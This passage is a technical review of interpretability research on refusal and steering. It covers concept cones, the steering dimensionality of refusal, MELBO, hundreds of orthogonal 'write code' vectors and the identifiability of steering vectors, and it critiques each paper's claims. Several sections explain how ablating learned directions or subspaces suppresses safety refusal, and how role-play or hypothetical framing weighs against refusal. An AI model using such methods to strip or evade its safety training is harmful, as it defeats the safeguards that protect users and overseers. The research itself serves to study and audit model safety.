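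Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models support larger cones because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in the largest Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest. Width alone can't be the constraint, since even 1,536 dimensions have room for far more than five perpendicular directions. A more likely limit is the number of directions that the later layers respond to in the right way.

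### Cones for true and false statements

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a simpler behaviour. They gave models factual statements, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and restricted the answer to "Yes" or "No". They trained cones of one to five dimensions, drew 64 random directions from each and ablated them one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

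| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Five-dimensional cones work almost perfectly in the three larger models but not in the two smaller ones, which matches the pattern for refusal. A score near 50% is no evidence of control, because a model that failed to process the question and guessed between the two possible answers would get about half of them wrong. The irregular results for Qwen2.5 3B are probably due as much to the search as to the model, since a four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones and it would be odd if none of them scored above 45.1%.

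Yu and colleagues also compared the basis vectors with the difference-in-means vector. In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the others had cosines of about 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁸. They conclude that averaging captures only one facet of truth. But random directions in a model of this size have cosines of around 0.02, so values this close to zero suggest that the procedure kept the other basis vectors perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector. The stronger evidence is that ablating directions from the cone changed the models' answers but barely altered their predictions on unrelated instructions.

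Cones are hard to find for some concepts. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment, although earlier work had reported a single direction for it. For toxicity, they couldn't find even one direction that worked, so they had no good examples for training a cone.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

It is tempting to treat perpendicular directions as separate controls. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

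r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h

Ablating one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later computation can make the second component depend on the first. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the next MLP adds the value of the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 3). If a researcher ablates the first direction before the MLP, the MLP receives (0, 1) and adds nothing, so the second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 3.

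Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and tracked the cosine between each direction and the activations across layers. Ablating either direction weakened the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. They also note, citing earlier work, that the ordinary inner product may be the wrong measure of causal independence.

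They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions r and s are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(h, r) = cos(h after ablating s, r)

and the same holds with r and s exchanged. This covers any influence that passes through the layers in between, whether linear or not. To find such directions, they added a penalty to the loss for changes in these cosines. They left the last tenth of the layers out of the penalty, because constraining layers so close to the output would constrain the output too much. Two directions that control the same behaviour have to converge somewhere before the output, so they can be independent only up to some depth.

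In Gemma 2 2B, the search found a new direction that barely affected the difference-in-means vector and was barely affected by it. The researchers then looked for more directions, each independent of all the previous ones. In several models, they found a series of directions that each reduced refusal far more than random vectors did, though the later ones had weaker effects. This may be because the models have only a few independent directions, or because the search became too hard as the constraints accumulated.

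Ablating several of these directions together reduced refusal more than ablating one, with diminishing returns. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal has several mechanisms. The toy model allows a more modest interpretation. Suppose its two coordinates are a small part of a much longer activation, and no layer uses them before the model adds them up. Ablating one axis then leaves the component along the other unchanged and hardly alters the activation's length, so the cosines stay almost the same and the axes are very nearly representationally independent. Ablating both lowers the sum more than ablating one, but the behaviour still depends on one sum and one threshold. Independence up to a late layer therefore shows that a model has separate representations, which may all contribute to the same decision.

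They also acknowledge that training every direction on the same example responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions of activation space may control refusal too.

### What the different directions represent

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions in what safety training had changed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and recorded activations before and after. At each layer they fitted a linear map:

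h_after ≈ W h_before + b

The matrix W − I, where I is the identity, describes how the change depends on the activation. A singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that gives the size of its change. Pan and colleagues define the effective rank as the smallest number of directions whose σ² add up to at least a chosen share of the total. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 1 and 1, so the first direction has 82% of the total. The effective rank is then 1 at a threshold of 80% and 2 at a threshold of 90%.

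When the model was trained on example refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked at around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. When it was trained on pairs of better and worse responses instead, the effective rank was still rising at the last layer. The effective rank measures how many dimensions the changes from training span, and many of those dimensions may have little influence on refusal.

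In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal with high accuracy, and smaller ones responded to features of a prompt's wording. At layer 14, one smaller direction responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Pan and colleagues calculated how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the largest direction at layer 25, using a method that divides a value among the earlier values that produced it. The largest direction at layer 14 contributed 0.517 and the one for ChatGPT 0.094. The one for hypothetical scenes contributed −0.108, so it counted against refusal. Removing another of the smaller directions affected refusals of only one type of prompt, but removing the largest direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned in fine-tuning.

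This suggests that several features contribute to one dominant direction. The smaller directions partly reflect the training data, which the researchers assembled from several known types of disguised request. They expect the effective rank to rise with more varied data.

They also suggest that the usual refusal vector is a sum of several such features. But its cosine with each of the perpendicular directions was close to zero. A sum of k perpendicular parts of equal length has a cosine of 1/√k with each part, which is 0.5 for four parts and 0.1 for a hundred. If the vector is a sum, it must either combine many small contributions or lie mostly outside the directions they examined.

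Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represents refusal or harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that the chat system adds. The informative cases are harmless instructions that a model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. Activations at the last instruction token clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last prompt token clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

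The difference between cluster averages gave a harmfulness direction at one place and a refusal direction at the other. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, an angle of 84°. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so someone who identified refusal directions only by whether they cause refusals would count both.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether the prompt could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. They conclude that the harmfulness direction, unlike the refusal direction, alters the model's judgement of the request.

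The experiment shows that the two directions do different things, but it can't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The author replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a vector that makes words of refusal more likely, and that "No" is such a word here. The vector could therefore produce "No" whatever the model's judgement about the cake. Zhao and colleagues report that it also produces "No" for a plainly harmful request, where the model would otherwise say "Certainly".

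### Measuring how many dimensions control takes

A cone shows how many directions can work, but not how many are needed. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured the second quantity. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions, t, of a subspace that can reliably induce the behaviour by addition and suppress it by ablation. Let S(k) be the percentage of responses that remain coherent and show the intended change when the researchers steer with k dimensions. For both interventions, they expect

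S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Control should improve, or at least not decline, as the subspace grows, and then level off once the subspace is large enough. S(t) also has to be high, because a method that never works gives a flat curve too.

They tested subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the subspaces from the difference in activations within each of 200 contrasting pairs, using three methods. K-means divides the differences into k groups and uses the average of each, so with k = 1 it returns the difference-in-means vector. Singular value decomposition finds the k directions that together account for the most squared length of the differences. Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference. Additive steering adds a weighted sum of the k directions to the activation, and ablation removes the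 activation's whole component in the subspace they span.

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal. Safety refusal is the trained response to harmful requests. In what they call general refusal, the model declines even harmless questions, such as one about nuclear fusion, because it was instructed to decline everything.

Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models, in that one direction was enough both to induce and to suppress it, and further dimensions added little. Several directions worked equally well. All three extraction methods gave effective control in Qwen, as did K-means and singular value decomposition in Llama. This is limited evidence that the directions are distinct, because singular value decomposition returns nearly the same vector as averaging when the pairs share a large average difference. Principal component analysis subtracts that average, so its success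 in Qwen is stronger evidence. But its first component can still point in nearly the same direction as the average if the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they show the contrast.

The results for general refusal were different. In Llama, control with K-means stopped improving after three dimensions, and ablation was ineffective in every setting, even with five dimensions. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made many responses incoherent. The subspaces for safety refusal did little to suppress general refusal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the geometry of refusal depends on its context.

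The failure with five dimensions doesn't show that general refusal has a steering dimensionality of six or more. Other methods might find a smaller subspace that works, or there may be no linear subspace that does. The two experiments also differed in more than the kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before any response, for safety refusal, but at the end of a finished response for general refusal. The second set of vectors may therefore capture the presence of a refusal in the text and little about the decision to refuse. They also ablated over a fixed band of middle layers, although the best layers may differ between the two kinds of refusal.

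Incoherent responses count as failures, so S(k) can fall because a larger subspace damages the model, even if it captures the behaviour better. This happened in Qwen at three and five dimensions. The test covers two fairly small models and one behaviour, and Wang and colleagues call for work on more models and other behaviours, such as persona traits and writing styles.

### How one can be enough when there are several

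The cone result and the one-dimensional result are compatible because they concern different quantities. Steering dimensionality is the dimension of the smallest subspace that gives reliable control. The dimension of a concept cone is closer to a maximum, since researchers enlarge the cone for as long as every direction in it still works. By definition, each direction in the cone controls the behaviour on its own. If they all do so reliably, the steering dimensionality is 1, however large the cone is.

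The toy model has both properties. Any single direction between its two axes can start or stop the behaviour, yet these directions form a two-dimensional cone. The size of the cone also depends on the threshold. If the behaviour appeared at a sum above 2 instead of 4, ablating a direction would stop it only if the direction lay between about 10° and 80°, and no two directions in that range are perpendicular. A search for a cone with two perpendicular basis vectors would then fail, even though the model would still add the same two coordinates. Whether a search finds a five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't prove whether there are five mechanisms or fewer.

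Extra dimensions added little for Wang and colleagues because they began with a strong direction, which left little for others to improve. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a gain from ablating several independent directions together because each direction had a weaker effect on its own, so each could contribute something.

The experiments on what the directions represent also suggest that several representations contribute to a single decision. Harmfulness and the framing of a request have their own directions, which influence a dominant refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise reports that distinct refusal directions produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. One direction can therefore control whether the model refuses, even if the model reaches that decision in several ways.

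Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the remaining dimensions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless ones. Over-refusal needed substantially more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations. Variance doesn't measure how much a direction controls behaviour, so this result doesn't show that over-refusal can be steered along more directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) used a much faster method to find multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Winninger says that how subspaces from different methods relate still needs study.

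Repetitive training data may also partly explain the low dimension of safety refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B, whose training examples often begin refusals with the same few words. He subtracted the average harmless activation from the activations on harmful prompts and found that the differences had a stable rank between 1 and 3. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2.

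Labunets traces this to the first word of each refusal. Training raises the probability of that word, so if every refusal starts with the same word, every example pushes the activations in a similar direction. For a table that records only each example's first word, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals have the same first word and 4 if four first words are equally common.

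He tested the idea by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating the difference-in-means vector removed less of the refusal. The experiment covers one small model and tests only the removal of a single vector, so a larger subspace might still control the behaviour. The results indicate that a behaviour's dimension can change with the wording of the examples a model learned it from.

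## The view that many different directions produce the same behaviour

The largest refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found have five dimensions. Jacob G-W's *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) reports more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which makes a small chat model write code. If so many unrelated-looking vectors have the same effect, a researcher who extracts one learns how to cause the behaviour but may learn little about how the model represents it.

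Other researchers have since used ordinary training to find dissimilar vectors with similar effects, and two have argued that no behavioural experiment can identify one steering vector as the true one. This evidence is hard to judge, mainly because vectors can point in very different directions and still share a small component, which may produce the entire effect.

### Finding vectors without choosing a behaviour

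The code experiment builds on a search method called MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. To compute a difference-in-means vector, a researcher needs examples of the behaviour. MELBO needs only a prompt. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts θ by gradient ascent so that the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximises

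Σ ‖z_t(θ) − z_t(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

where z_t(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t when θ is added, z_t(0) is the same activation without steering, and the sum runs over the tokens. The length R is fixed in advance, since the search could otherwise increase the change just by making θ longer.

When R was small, the model's text barely changed, and when R was large, the text turned into gibberish. For most prompts, there was a range in between where the text stayed fluent but the model behaved differently. Random vectors had no such range. If a random vector of the same length as a successful learned vector changed anything, it usually made the model rephrase its normal answer. Mack and Turner infer that the learned vectors lie along directions that the later layers use.

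Training from different random starting points produces different vectors, and requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones makes them more varied. Of 32 perpendicular vectors trained on one prompt in a 14-billion-parameter model, most only rephrased the answer, but four changed it substantially. Two of those four made the model treat ambiguous questions, such as how to mine for diamonds, as questions about a fantasy game. In a smaller model, a vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

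### Hundreds of perpendicular code vectors

Mack and Turner used perpendicularity to find new behaviours, while Jacob G-W used it to look for other vectors that produce the same behaviour. The experiment started with a MELBO vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat (d = 2,048) reply in Python when added at layer 8. Jacob G-W then used gradient descent to search for another vector that would produce the same average activation at layer 16 as the original did, on one prompt. After each step, Jacob G-W removed any component along the original vector and all the vectors found so far, then repeated the search once a vector was finished.

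The search produced 1,558 vectors, out of a possible 2,048, before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. Well into the 800s, most vectors still made the model write code. For example, the original vector made it define a Python class that stored a name, a description and dimensions, and the 893rd made it write a similar class in JavaScript. The next vector made the model refuse and then attempt code, and most outputs beyond about the 1,032nd vector contained no code. Jacob G-W repeated the search from vectors that made the model answer like an alien species or set a maths or science problem, and found roughly 800 vectors for each.

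These counts are approximate because they come mainly from reading outputs for a single prompt, although the effect also appeared on other prompts. The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model answered as it would have without steering.

### How little of one direction they need to share

One explanation is that the model has a single direction for writing code and that every successful vector has some component along it. Perpendicular vectors can both have a component along the same direction, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do along the horizontal axis.

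There is a limit to how many perpendicular vectors can do this. Let u be the true direction, with length 1, and let v₁, …, v_n be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The cosine between u and each v is also the component of u along that v. The squares of these components cannot add up to more than the squared length of u:

(v₁ · u)² + … + (v_n · u)² ≤ 1

If every cosine is at least ε, the left side is at least nε², so

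n ≤ 1/ε²

The squared cosines between u and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1, so at most 11 such vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 or more with u, however many dimensions the model has. For 800 vectors to all have a cosine of at least ε with u, ε can be no larger than about 0.035. The original vector also contributes to this sum. If its cosine with u were 0.6, ε for the other 800 could be no larger than about 0.028.

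The 1/ε² limit depends on the vectors being almost exactly perpendicular. If their pairwise cosines can be as high as 0.01, 12 vectors instead of 11 can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same fixed direction. If pairwise cosines can exceed 0.09, the square of 0.3, the limit disappears and the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. Jacob G-W enforced perpendicularity up to rounding error, so the limit applies here.

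A shared component of 0.035 is small but could be enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose the toy model from the previous sections added up 800 coordinates instead of two. Each axis would have a cosine of only 1/√800, or about 0.035, with the direction that raises all 800 equally, but a long enough push along any axis would still produce the behaviour. The lengths in the experiment are consistent with this. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 pushes the activation by 0.7 along u. At length 7 it pushes by only about 0.25, which might be too weak. The original vector could reach 0.7 at length 7 with a cosine of 0.1.

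There is also a general argument for a shared direction. Let s be any smooth score of how strongly an activation leads to code. For a small push v,

s(h + v) ≈ s(h) + g · v

where g is the gradient of s, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Every small push that raises the score must have a positive component along g. But the gradient can differ between prompts and tokens, and a push of length 20 may not be small enough for the approximation to hold.

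The weakness of this explanation is that random vectors would often work too. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one in 18 exceeds 0.035. At that cosine to u, a vector of length 20 pushes 0.7 along u. If that were enough, about 5% of random vectors of this length should make the model write code. Trying a few hundred of them would be a simple test.

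### Why the average of the vectors fails

Jacob G-W also averaged some of the code vectors. The average of the first two only sometimes produced code. The average of the first three produced an ordinary prose answer, and the average of the first twenty left the model's usual response unchanged.

A reader of the post pointed out that these averages were much shorter than the original vectors. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length a has length a/√n, because their sum has length a√n and averaging divides it by n. With a = 20, the averages of two, three and twenty vectors have lengths of about 14, 11.5 and 4.5. Multiplying an average by √n restores its length to 20, and averages rescaled this way did make the model write code.

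A hidden common direction could explain the result, but not why the plain average of three vectors failed. Adding vectors reinforces whatever they share. If twenty vectors each have a component of 0.7 along u, their rescaled average has a component of 0.7 × √20, or about 3.1. Plain averaging leaves the shared component at 0.7 and shrinks only the parts that differ, so the plain average should work too if a common direction were the whole explanation. Because it failed, the component along one fixed direction can't be all that matters.

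A rule based on length would fit the results better. Under this rule, the later layers respond to the total length of the push within a subspace of about 800 dimensions, whatever its direction there, and the model writes code when this length exceeds roughly 14. Single vectors of length 20 and rescaled averages would then work, the average of two vectors would be borderline, and shortened vectors and averages of more than two would fail. The original vector worked at length 7, so it would need a stronger effect per unit of length. The rule also implies that the vectors would produce code when reversed, which a single common direction rules out. This would be easy to check.

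For other behaviours, combining the vectors was less reliable. Rescaled averages of the alien vectors gave outputs that kept the original's style but had less to do with the subject of the prompt. With rescaled averages of the vectors for maths and science problems, the model sometimes wrote problems and sometimes something else. These vectors therefore don't form a concept cone, in which every such mixture would have to work. Jacob G-W tried only equal mixtures of the code vectors, which isn't enough to show that they form one.

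### Redundancy, unnatural inputs and merging

Jacob G-W considered whether the model stores common concepts redundantly. Code occurs with many other concepts, so a model in superposition might benefit from having several directions for code and using whichever interferes least with the rest of the activation. If so, common concepts should have more vectors than rare ones.

The first measurements seemed to fit the idea that the vectors are redundant copies of one concept. For code, the model's next-token predictions under each new vector stayed close to those under the original vector until around the 700th. Far fewer vectors matched this closely for talking like an alien or for maths and science problems. But when Jacob G-W read the outputs, these behaviours also continued for about 800 vectors. Redundancy would predict fewer vectors for talking like an alien, which is surely rarer than writing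 code, so the similar counts are evidence against it. Jacob G-W also doubted that a model would need 800 copies of one concept.

Another reader suggested that each vector might stand for one token common in code, and that the model then plans its answer around that token. There could plausibly be several hundred such tokens. The suggestion would explain why mixtures of vectors often fail, but not why the rescaled averages worked for code.

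The vectors may instead be unnatural inputs that have no role in the model's normal operation. Their length suggests this, as do the oversized task vectors of Shih and colleagues. But the search had no penalty for length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist, and an arbitrary disturbance that worked on the training prompt would probably not work on others. Jacob G-W proposed letting the model write code without steering and checking whether its activations contain the vectors. If they don't, the model does not use the vectors to write code, even though it responds to them.

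The explanation with the most direct evidence is that layers 9 to 16 turn many different inputs into nearly the same activation. Since these layers are non-linear, perpendicular inputs needn't stay perpendicular. One reader added the published vectors at layer 8 on an unrelated prompt about feeding a cat and compared the activations at layer 16. The later vectors produced activations nearly parallel to those from the first vector, while randomly initialised vectors produced much less similar ones. Activations from the last vectors in the list, which often fail to produce code, were also less closely aligned with those from the first.

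This agreement would be weak evidence on the training prompt, because the search selected vectors for producing the same activation at layer 16. The cat prompt is better evidence because the search did not use it. Soligo and colleagues found a similar pattern for misalignment, where an adapter almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction moved the activations in later layers towards it. A behaviour can therefore have hundreds of directions at layer 8 and perhaps only one at layer 16.

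Merging suggests treating the directions that start a behaviour separately from those that carry it later, though it doesn't explain why the layers respond to so many inputs. *Deep causal transcoding*, a successor to MELBO, separates them by training a small network to imitate ten or more consecutive layers. The network's input directions work as steering vectors, and researchers can ablate its output directions to change the behaviour.

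### Dissimilar vectors from ordinary training

Jacob G-W's evidence comes from an informal experiment on one small model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, ran a more systematic test on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They started with models that had improved at tasks such as maths, science and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. For each one, they froze the version from before this training, added one trainable vector at each of 16 layers, and trained the vectors to reproduce the improved model's predictions. On most tasks, this recovered more than 85% of the improvement.

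Cai and colleagues next trained a second set of vectors, each perpendicular to the first set's vector at the same layer, then a third set perpendicular to both, and so on, and tested each set on its own. In the smallest model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy on science questions and the eighth reached 62.0%. Later sets generally did worse, though accuracy declined more slowly in the larger models. Jacob G-W had trained later vectors on the activations an earlier vector produced. Cai and colleagues instead trained every set on the model's predictions, so the later sets didn't have to imitate the first.

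They warn against reading the number of successful sets as a number of dimensions, and give an example with two coordinates. Suppose an activation (x, y) produces two outputs, x + y and x, and the aim is to raise both by 1. The push (1, 0) does this exactly. The best push perpendicular to it is (0, 1), which raises x + y by 1 and leaves x unchanged, reducing the squared error from 2 to 1. Two perpendicular vectors are therefore useful for reaching the same fixed change in the outputs.

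If the outputs were equally sensitive to every direction, the second search in this example would return the zero vector, because adding any perpendicular vector would move the outputs away from the target. Useful perpendicular vectors are therefore evidence that the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others, or that its response is non-linear. They aren't evidence of a separate mechanism for each vector.

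The trained vectors also lay mostly outside the directions along which activations vary most. At each layer, Cai and colleagues measured how much of the vectors' squared length lay in the 10% of principal components with the highest variance. The trained vectors had only 1–2% there, while a random vector would have about 10%. When the researchers confined the vectors to the top 30% of components, accuracy hardly improved. This fits the idea that effective vectors push activations in ways that ordinary text rarely does.

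Training can also produce dissimilar solutions without a requirement that they be perpendicular. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B examples of a function's inputs and outputs, such as those of 3x + 2. They referred to the function by a random six-letter code name and trained a vector to add at the tokens of that name. The steered model could then describe the function in words or code, although it had not been trained to do so. Repeating the training with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

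They also tried a more obvious vector, the average activation for the real concept minus the activation for the code name. It worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. So a researcher who took either kind of vector to be the model's representation of the function would have had no reason to expect the other.

Cai and colleagues found more consistency between training runs. When they compared vectors learned from different versions of the improved model, vectors at the same position in two sequences were more alike than vectors at different positions. The results may differ because Wang, Engels and colleagues only had to change what a code name meant, while Cai and colleagues had to improve many answers with vectors added at every token.

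Results from different sets of prompts are harder to interpret. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from seven types of prompt. On average, all seven types shifted behaviour as intended, and none was clearly best, although the vectors often pointed in different directions. But the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the activation differences within individual prompt pairs pointed the same way. The seven vectors could therefore be noisy estimates of one direction rather than seven distinct directions that produce the same behaviour.

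In their work on whether models mention hints, Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors computed on different question sets. Vectors for some sets had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. The vector from the BBH set aligned with none of them but still worked on questions from MMLU, another of the sets. They conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. However, the BBH vector came from layer 3, much earlier than usual, so the difference in direction may only reflect the difference in depth. This makes the result weaker evidence than perpendicular vectors at the same layer would be.

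### Whether experiments can single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the most general claim in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that observations cannot determine their values even in principle, because infinitely many vectors produce the same outputs. They argue that this holds even for a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer.

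Their proof uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the model's logits respond to small changes in the activation. For a weak push,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v gives

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits, to this approximation. If an activation has three coordinates and the logits depend only on the first two, for example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) are equivalent. Multiplying v₀ by any number gives another equivalent vector, and the null space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of J, the number of dimensions to which the logits respond.

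The proof correctly shows that many vectors can produce the same behaviour, but they all share the component that produces it and differ only in components that have no effect on it. In the example, both vectors have (2, 1) as their first two coordinates. The proof therefore doesn't establish a second way of producing the behaviour, and the 1/ε² limit still applies to any of these vectors that are perpendicular to each other.

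It also requires a null space. A model's vocabulary is far larger than d, so J can have rank d, in which case only the zero vector satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank, which counts only singular values above a small threshold and so leaves out directions with very weak effects, is much lower. But they estimated it from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from J. Depending on the layer, they found effective ranks of 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B.

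These numbers measure how activations vary, not how strongly the output responds to them. The vectors of Cai and colleagues, for example, work well but lie mostly in directions along which activations vary little. If each prompt supplied one activation, the rank couldn't have exceeded 200 for any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the low-variance directions coincide with the null space of J. Measuring the output's sensitivity directly would be a better test.

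J also depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt can have an effect on another. Two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if their difference lies in the null space of J for every prompt. In a model with d = 2,048 where J has rank 139 on each prompt, as few as 15 prompts could leave no common null space, if the dimensions that have an effect were different for each (15 × 139 = 2,085). Venkatesh and Kurapath expect prompts to share most of their null space because it depends on the model's weights, which are fixed. But J also depends on the activations, which vary with the prompt, so the overlap has to be measured.

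*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an earlier abstract of the work, lists conditions under which researchers could recover a unique direction, including sparsity and consistent results across layers or kinds of prompt. The later paper leaves open whether sparsity or similar constraints would let them recover one in practice.

### What the perturbation tests measure

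Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim on five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to it, and compared responses steered with the original and altered vectors on 100 prompts. Averaged over ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d between the responses was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

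The differences may be even smaller than these figures. With 100 responses in each group, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.14, so two groups drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, ignoring sign. But the test is weak evidence about alternative directions. The researchers did not scale v to length 1, so the added vector could be much shorter than v. If v had length 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6°. The result would then show that steering tolerates a small error in the vector, but not that the added part can steer.

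A separate test on logits did use vectors of equal length. Adding a vector perpendicular to v and just as long moved the logits 85–105% as much as v did in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that most directions have no effect on the output, although the added vector may still leave the trait unchanged.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison from the same test. They measured the distance between the logits under v and under v plus a perpendicular vector, then divided it by the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector of the same length. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, which they take as evidence that perpendicular additions do less damage. However, the random vector replaces v, while the perpendicular one is added to it. In many dimensions, two random vectors of equal length are √2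 times that length apart. A model that responded linearly and equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, even with no null space. The Qwen ratios are close to this value, so only the Llama ratios suggest an effect beyond the one this geometry predicts.

Some of the trait scores were also less stable. When the researchers compared v with its perturbed version on several kinds of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the classifiers' greater variance on these traits, but for a given difference in scores, more variance makes Cohen's d smaller.

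Venkatesh and Kurapath's most striking result comes from comparing the difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered responses had similar trait scores, with Cohen's d below 0.27 in every case. The pair with a cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, had a Cohen's d of 0.19. They describe these two vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions, though the angle between them is 123°.

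Two vectors can also produce similar scores because neither has much effect. Ruling this out requires comparing the responses under each vector with unsteered ones, which the researchers don't report doing for the principal components. The first principal component may reflect the subject or length of the prompts rather than the trait. Its sign is arbitrary, so the same analysis could equally have returned a cosine of 0.54. If the component did raise the sentiment score as much as the difference-in-means vector, reversing it would be informative, because a linear effect would then lower the score. The code vectors are better evidence of an effect, because the model didn't write code without them.

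## The view that behaviour follows curves rather than straight lines

Cones, subspaces and collections of code vectors all consist of straight directions. Some researchers think that counting directions is the wrong approach for many concepts, because the activations that represent such a concept lie along a curve. The direction from one value of the concept to the next then changes along the curve, so no fixed vector can match it at every point.

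### Days of the week on a circle

In the best-known example, Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4° further round. Thursday is then at 154.3°, or (−0.90, 0.43), and the straight step from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Halfway along this step, the activation is (0.05, 0.22), which points between Tuesday and Wednesday but is less than a quarter as long as the activation for any day. Rotating Monday by 77.1° gives the same direction at full length.

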